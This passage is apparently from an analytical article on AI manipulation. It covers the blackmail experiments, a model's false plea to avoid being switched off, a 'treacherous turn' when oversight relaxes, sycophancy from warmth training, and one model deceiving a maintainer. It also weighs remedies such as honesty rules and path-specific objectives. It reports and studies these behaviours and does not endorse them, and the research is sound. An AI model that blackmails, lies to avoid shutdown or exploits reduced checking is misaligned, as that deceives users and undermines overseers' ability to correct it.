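| Reasoning from a goal | Removing the threat to the goal, or providing a better way to reach it | Models almost never did harm when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, but many still blackmailed when their replacement would pursue the same goal |
| Imitation of characters | Changing the AI's name or the stories it learned from | Names other than Claude made sabotage more common, and stories about well-behaved AIs made blackmail less common |
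| Functional emotion | Strengthening or weakening the emotion's representation without changing the facts | Steering had large effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and modest ones in Gemma4-31B |

Each explanation has some support, and more than one can be true because they can describe different parts of the same process. The model might have learned from human writing what desperate characters do. A deadline might then activate its representation of desperation and make a drastic option more likely, and the model might identify the affair as the best leverage by reasoning about its goal.

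Something similar can happen in people. Anderson and Bushman describe script theory, in which children who watch violence on television learn scripts that define situations and guide their behaviour. A script can include an emotion as a condition, so that a child retaliates against an insult only when very angry. A child who follows such a script is imitating what he has seen, but he may also be angry and want the insults to stop.

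A more informative experiment would steer a model towards desperation in the version of the scenario with no threat and no conflict of goals. If the model still blackmailed the executive, the representation of desperation could produce the behaviour even when blackmail served no purpose. If the model did not, desperation probably works by making it more willing to use drastic means when it has something to gain.

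The blackmail in the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably both a means to a goal and, in the functional sense, emotional. Nothing in the experiments suggests that making the executive suffer was itself a goal. Manipulation does not require even functional emotions. The simulated recommender described earlier had no neural network and no representation of desperation, yet it learned to shift its users' political preferences.

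## What concern for the person would change

An indifferent system has a reason to manipulate someone whenever manipulation works better than honesty. A system with concern for the person might refrain, and a small calculation shows when it would.

### How much concern is enough

Suppose again that a software agent wants its operator to let it finish a task, and that finishing is worth V points to it. This time an honest request succeeds with probability 0.3. A false plea that the agent is terrified of being switched off succeeds with probability 0.7, but costs the operator 1 point in distress. The agent gives her cost a weight, w, which is zero if it is indifferent, positive if it has concern for her and negative if it is hostile. It chooses the option with the higher score:

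score = V × probability of success − w × cost to the operator

The honest request scores 0.3V and the plea scores 0.7V − w, so the agent manipulates her with the plea whenever w is below 0.4V. That threshold is 4 when V is 10 and 40 when V is 100.

| Weight on the operator's cost | Honest request, V = 10 | False plea, V = 10 | Honest request, V = 100 | False plea, V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (hostility) | 3 | 8 | 30 | 71 |
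| 0 (indifference) | 3 | 7 | 30 | 70 |
| 5 (modest concern) | 3 | 2 | 30 | 65 |
| 50 (strong concern) | 3 | −43 | 30 | 20 |

Indifference is enough for manipulation, and hostility only adds to the score of a plea that the agent would have chosen anyway. The agent with a weight of 5 is honest when little is at stake but lies when the stakes are high. Its concern is just as real when it lies, but the goal outweighs it. Similarly, a person who would never lie to a friend over a parking space might lie to her to stay out of prison.

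How much concern the agent needs also depends on how much more often a lie succeeds than an honest request. If honest requests succeeded 65% of the time, a weight of just over 0.5 would keep the agent honest at V = 10. An operator who listens to reasonable requests therefore gives the agent less reason to manipulate her, whatever its attitude to her. This fits Anthropic's observation that Claude Opus 4 preferred to email pleas rather than blackmail someone when the scenario gave it more options.

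The calculation assumes that the operator's loss stays the same as V rises. This is often wrong, because an agent with more to gain may also ask for more. If the loss were always a tenth of V, a weight above 4 would be enough for any value of V. Modest concern is least reliable when the system has a lot to gain and the person has little to lose.

### Lies for the person's own good

Sometimes believing a lie is good for the person. If believing the plea would make the operator 1 point better off, perhaps because stopping the task would destroy some of her own work, the plea scores 0.7V + w, so more concern gives the agent more reason to lie.

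The same can happen when the manipulator wants nothing for itself. Suppose taking the drug is worth 10 points to the patient who needs it but does not want it. An honest explanation persuades him three times out of ten. A made-up story about someone who refused the drug and died persuades him seven times out of ten, but the needless fear it causes takes away 1 point. His expected benefit is 3 points from the explanation and 6 from the story. A doctor who cares only about his welfare should tell him the story, and the more she cares, the stronger her reason to tell it.

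Respect for his judgement might stop her. Suppose she counts manipulating him as bad in itself, by an amount r. She will lie if 3w is greater than r. With a weight of 1 on his welfare, she stays honest if r is above 3, but with a weight of 5, r has to be above 15. So developers who strengthened a system's concern for people's welfare, without also strengthening its respect for their judgement, might get more manipulation. Irving's concern for Tonya may have been why he manipulated her.

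One objection is that a doctor with real concern would think further ahead. The patient might discover the lie and stop trusting doctors. In an honest conversation, he might mention an allergy she did not know about. These are good reasons for honesty in most cases, but they are weaker when the manipulator is confident that it is right and that nobody will find out, as a very capable system might often be.

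### Indifference that looks like concern

An indifferent agent may treat someone well for a long time. Suppose each round of honest cooperation with the operator earns the agent 1 point, and after each round there is a 0.9 probability of another. The expected total from cooperating is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. Exploiting the operator's trust would earn 8 points once and end the relationship. The agent therefore cooperates, and the operator cannot tell from its behaviour whether it cares about her.

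The agent switches from cooperating with her to exploiting her when the probability of another round drops below 0.875. At 0.5, for example, cooperation is worth only 2, so the agent exploits her at once. She might cause the switch herself by mentioning that she will probably replace the software soon. The agent's attitude to her does not change, since it only ever had instrumental consideration for her.

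If the person loses 8 points when exploited and the agent, out of concern for her, gives her loss a weight of 1, exploiting her is worth nothing to it overall, so it will cooperate even in a round it knows is the last.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a similar change a treacherous turn. He imagined a system that behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise confine it or switch it off, and that turns on them once it is strong enough that they can't stop it. In the calculation, such a system gains more from exploitation as its power grows. If the operator gives the agent administrator access and this raises the value of exploitation from 8 points to 12, the agent will turn on her even though the probability of another round is still 0.9. Her trust can have the same effect, because she checks its work less after a long run of good repairs.

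Bostrom's system foresees the turn and hides its intentions until then. The agent in the calculation doesn't need such a plan, because it could choose the better option in each round without ever considering what it would do if circumstances changed. Someone who read all its earlier reasoning would then find no signs of treachery, because it hadn't planned any.

### Guaranteeing the goal

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention can be adapted to help distinguish concern for a person from good treatment that only serves the system's goal. The tester guarantees that the system will reach its goal whatever it does, then checks whether it still treats the person well.

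If the operator is certain to let the task finish, the honest request scores V and the false plea scores V − w. An agent with concern for her prefers the request, and a hostile one prefers the plea. An indifferent agent has no reason to prefer either, so it might treat her well by chance or out of habit. The test is therefore more informative if treating her well lowers the system's score. Suppose a customer has already renewed her subscription for as long as the company will exist, and asks the chat assistant a question. Answering lowers the assistant's score by half a point and is worth 1 point to her. The assistant has a reason to answer only if it gives her good a weight above 0.5. A tester could estimate that weight by raising the penalty until the assistant stopped answering.

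*Ex Machina* ends with something like this test. Once the doors open, Ava has what she wanted, and she could free Caleb in a moment. But if he might still raise the alarm, her goal is not guaranteed. This illustrates the main difficulty with the test, which is that the system has to believe its goal is guaranteed. A system that suspects it is being tested may behave well because its future depends on the result.

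A model that has no concern for the person but has learned polite habits may also stay polite when politeness no longer benefits it, much as the CoinRun agent kept running past the coin. And a system that passes when kindness requires it to give up little may still fail when it has a lot to gain, like the agent with a weight of 5. A tester would therefore also need to include cases where the system could gain a lot by treating the person badly.

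The closest thing to the test so far is the version of the blackmail experiments in which models faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. Models almost never harmed anyone in that version. This is evidence against hostility, but it doesn't show concern for people, because an indifferent system with nothing to gain would have behaved the same way.

### Giving machines something to lose

Some researchers want to build concern into machines. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising feelings and performing suitable responses. They think this work promotes sociopathic behaviour because it neglects affect. They conclude that protecting people requires AI that is "artificially vulnerable" and fully empathic.

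Christov-Moore's colleagues include Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who studied Elliot. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* outlines a design that Damasio and Kingson Man proposed in 2019. Designers would give a system internal variables that represent its health and have it try to keep them in balance. Undesirable actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it. Damasio says that an empathic AI must plan and act as if harm and benefit to others were happening to itself.

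This proposal combines vulnerability with weight on other people's good, and a system could have one without the other. Vulnerability gives the system something of its own to protect, which raises V whenever someone might damage it or switch it off. Alone, it would make the system more like Ava. The weight on other people's good comes only from the link between their harm and the system's health. Crable makes the related point that threatening an AI with shutdown if it misbehaves might only teach it to avoid detection.

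Even linking the system's health to the operator's welfare could have bad effects, because the system can only respond to the signs of harm it detects. If its health falls whenever she seems distressed, it can restore its health by solving her problem, but also by telling her something comforting but false or by avoiding her. To produce concern, its health would have to depend on how well her life is going, which is much harder to measure than her mood.

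The claim that empathic AI is necessary also seems too strong. In Campos and colleagues' meta-analysis, antisocial groups had almost as much affective empathy as others, so a lack of it probably explains little of people's antisocial behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues made a model blackmail much less often by training it on documents and stories, without giving it any artificial vulnerability. Neither finding rules out that artificial empathy would help.

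Asking a model to be kind may not achieve much either. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California, told Crable that chatbots readily took on callous personalities when she prompted them to, but that strongly pro-social prompts left them "kind of neutral". The models had probably already been through safety training, so the prompts may have had little left to improve.

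### AI mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed instead that developers give AI systems something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby (Fortune, 2025). This instinct protects the baby although the mother is far more intelligent and powerful. In Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*, he says that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants". Fortune also reports his prediction that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and his view that people should not try to dominate such systems.

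Hinton wants the calculation to include a weight so large that no realistic goal could outweigh it. This makes sense as protection against a system that would otherwise overpower people, which was his main worry, but it offers less protection against manipulation. Loving parents manipulate toddlers, often for good reasons, by telling them the sweets have run out, distracting them, bribing them or frightening them with stories. A baby has little judgement to respect, but most people who use AI systems are adults.

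A mother's concern also favors her own child over other people. She might lie to a stranger to get her sick child seen by a doctor sooner. Suppose a system gives its user's good a weight of 50 and everyone else's a weight of 0. When it deals with other people on her behalf, V is her benefit, so the more it cares about her, the more reason it has to manipulate them. The maintainer Mythos 5 tried to deceive was this kind of outsider.

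The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton's proposal was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. CNN also reported that Hinton did not know how to build the instinct he proposed. Hinton could reply to Li that machines that sometimes tell kind lies would be far better than machines that take over. That seems right, but people would then depend on the machines' judgment of what is good for them and have little chance to correct it.

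### A warm manner

It is much easier to give a model a caring manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbots' 3,667 replies in a warmer style, and trained five language models on the results. A 2025 version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher), reproduces the instructions to GPT-4o, which were to write as someone's closest and most supportive friend would, but to preserve every fact and change only the style.

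The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions with clear answers, on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the type of question. Warmth training raised the probability of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

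Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the originals. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. Warmth therefore seems to have affected how the models answered people more than it affected their knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, and that the models learned the two together.

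These models are now old, and developers may have better ways to combine warmth with accuracy. The study still separates a warm manner from concern quite clearly. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer positive intent, so a model can count as warm without having any such intent. Nothing in the training rewarded good outcomes for users. The warm models were also least reliable with people who said they were sad, whereas someone concerned for a sad friend would be at least as careful as usual about her medicine. The cold models were blunt and more useful. For similar reasons, the "loving" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed closer to a manner than to concern.

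The warm models' errors do not prove that the models lack concern, because people who care about a friend also tell her white lies. The errors do not show manipulation either, since the models may have had no goal that agreeing with users would serve. A company that wanted to keep its customers would have such a goal, and the customers might encourage the agreement. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which people preferred flattering models to frank ones even when the flattery came with bad advice. If developers train a model on such preferences, they will reward flattery whether or not the model has any concern for the user.

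### A rule against manipulation

A developer can also try to make a system refuse to manipulate people, whatever it would gain. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. The version published in January 2026 says that Claude should never manipulate people, which it defines as influencing someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant. Falsely claiming to be terrified would therefore break the rule, but honestly reporting distress might not.

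The rule also covers kind lies, so Claude should not even claim to love a gift that it dislikes. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not say that nothing could have been done if that is false. It can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the user's grief reflects how much they cared. Emphasising these points is compassionate and leaves the user with no false belief.

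In the calculation, an absolute rule removes the false plea from the agent's options, so V no longer matters. Anthropic's rule on honesty is slightly weaker. The constitution lists a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, which no argument or benefit can override. Honesty is not on the list, but Askell and Carlsmith want it to work almost as if it were. One could represent this as a very large fixed penalty for manipulation. With a penalty of 1,000 and no concern for the person, the agent would lie only if V were above 2,500.

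Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, so they intend the rule to work alongside concern. They worry that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this does not help the person, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

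One of Askell and Carlsmith's arguments for honesty is instrumental. Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a single lie can damage trust in all its later conversations. This strengthens the incentive to cooperate, because even a customer who will never return can tell others that the system lied to her. But that incentive would not restrain an indifferent system that was confident nobody would find out. Askell and Carlsmith also treat honesty as part of being ethical.

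A rule works only if the system recognises the cases it covers. Askell and Carlsmith admit that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be complicated, and offer a warning sign. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out, it may be manipulating them. This helps with the customer who stays out of guilt, since she may well be upset to learn that the assistant chose its words to make her feel guilty. It is less helpful with a system that reasons its way around the rule. Mythos 5 often described the people it was deceiving as characters in an exercise, and a system that reasons this way would not expect to upset anyone. The constitution advises behaving as if the consequences may be real in this situation, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models,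 so it is unclear how far it applied to Mythos 5.

### Removing the incentive

Another approach changes what the system gains from influencing people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) note that nobody knows how to write a good score for some things, such as a person's political beliefs. They call a thing "delicate" if it is both hard to score and easy to harm by deliberate action. They propose training the agent so that it has no incentive to control anything delicate as a means to its goal.

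To do this, they change how training scores each action. They first estimate what the delicate thing would have been like if the agent had taken some default action. They then calculate the score that the agent's actual choice would have earned with the delicate thing in that state. The score therefore excludes any benefit that comes from changing the delicate thing.

Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and a shorter path earns 10, but a person is standing on the shorter path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the person's position marked as delicate, training scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way.

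The method makes an indifferent agent safer without making it care about the person. The agent will not use the person as a means, but if they fall into the river for some other reason, it will take the short path and benefit from the accident. Nothing in its objective gives it a reason to pull them out.

Training could treat the operator's sympathy as delicate in the same sense, scoring the false plea as if it had aroused only as much sympathy as an honest request. If the plea's whole advantage came from sympathy, its chance of success would count as 0.3 instead of 0.7. The request would score 0.3V and the plea 0.3V − w. An indifferent agent would have no reason to prefer the plea, and even the slightest concern would favour honesty at any value of V. The table compares this with a weight of 5 and with an absolute rule, assuming each works as intended.

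| Situation | Concern with a weight of 5 | Absolute rule against manipulation | No incentive to influence the person's state, and no concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| False plea, V = 10 | Asks honestly | Asks honestly | Has no reason to prefer the plea |
| False plea, V = 100 | Lies | Asks honestly | Has no reason to prefer the plea |
| A lie that would benefit the person | Has more reason to lie | Does not lie | Has no reason to lie |
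| Someone has fallen into the river | Helps if the cost is small enough | The rule does not apply | Takes the short path |

A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in a simulation of recommended articles, in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. It slowed the change in users' preferences without making the recommendations much less accurate, but the preferences still changed, as they did to some extent even when the system chose articles at random. The method is safe only if the delicate thing, in this case users' preferences, is stable enough that side effects are unlikely to do it much harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. They also note that experiments generally cannot show what the delicate thing would have been like over many steps, so designers have to rely on simulations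 or assumptions.

Designers would also have trouble deciding what to mark as delicate in conversation. The false plea works partly by giving the operator a false belief about the agent, so marking only her sympathy may not be enough. But an honest request also works by changing her beliefs, so if designers marked all of them as delicate, the agent would get no credit for telling her anything, true or false, and would have no reason to explain why it needs more time. Designers would have to separate the beliefs that give her a good reason from those that merely influence her. A rule against manipulation requires the system to make the same distinction itself.
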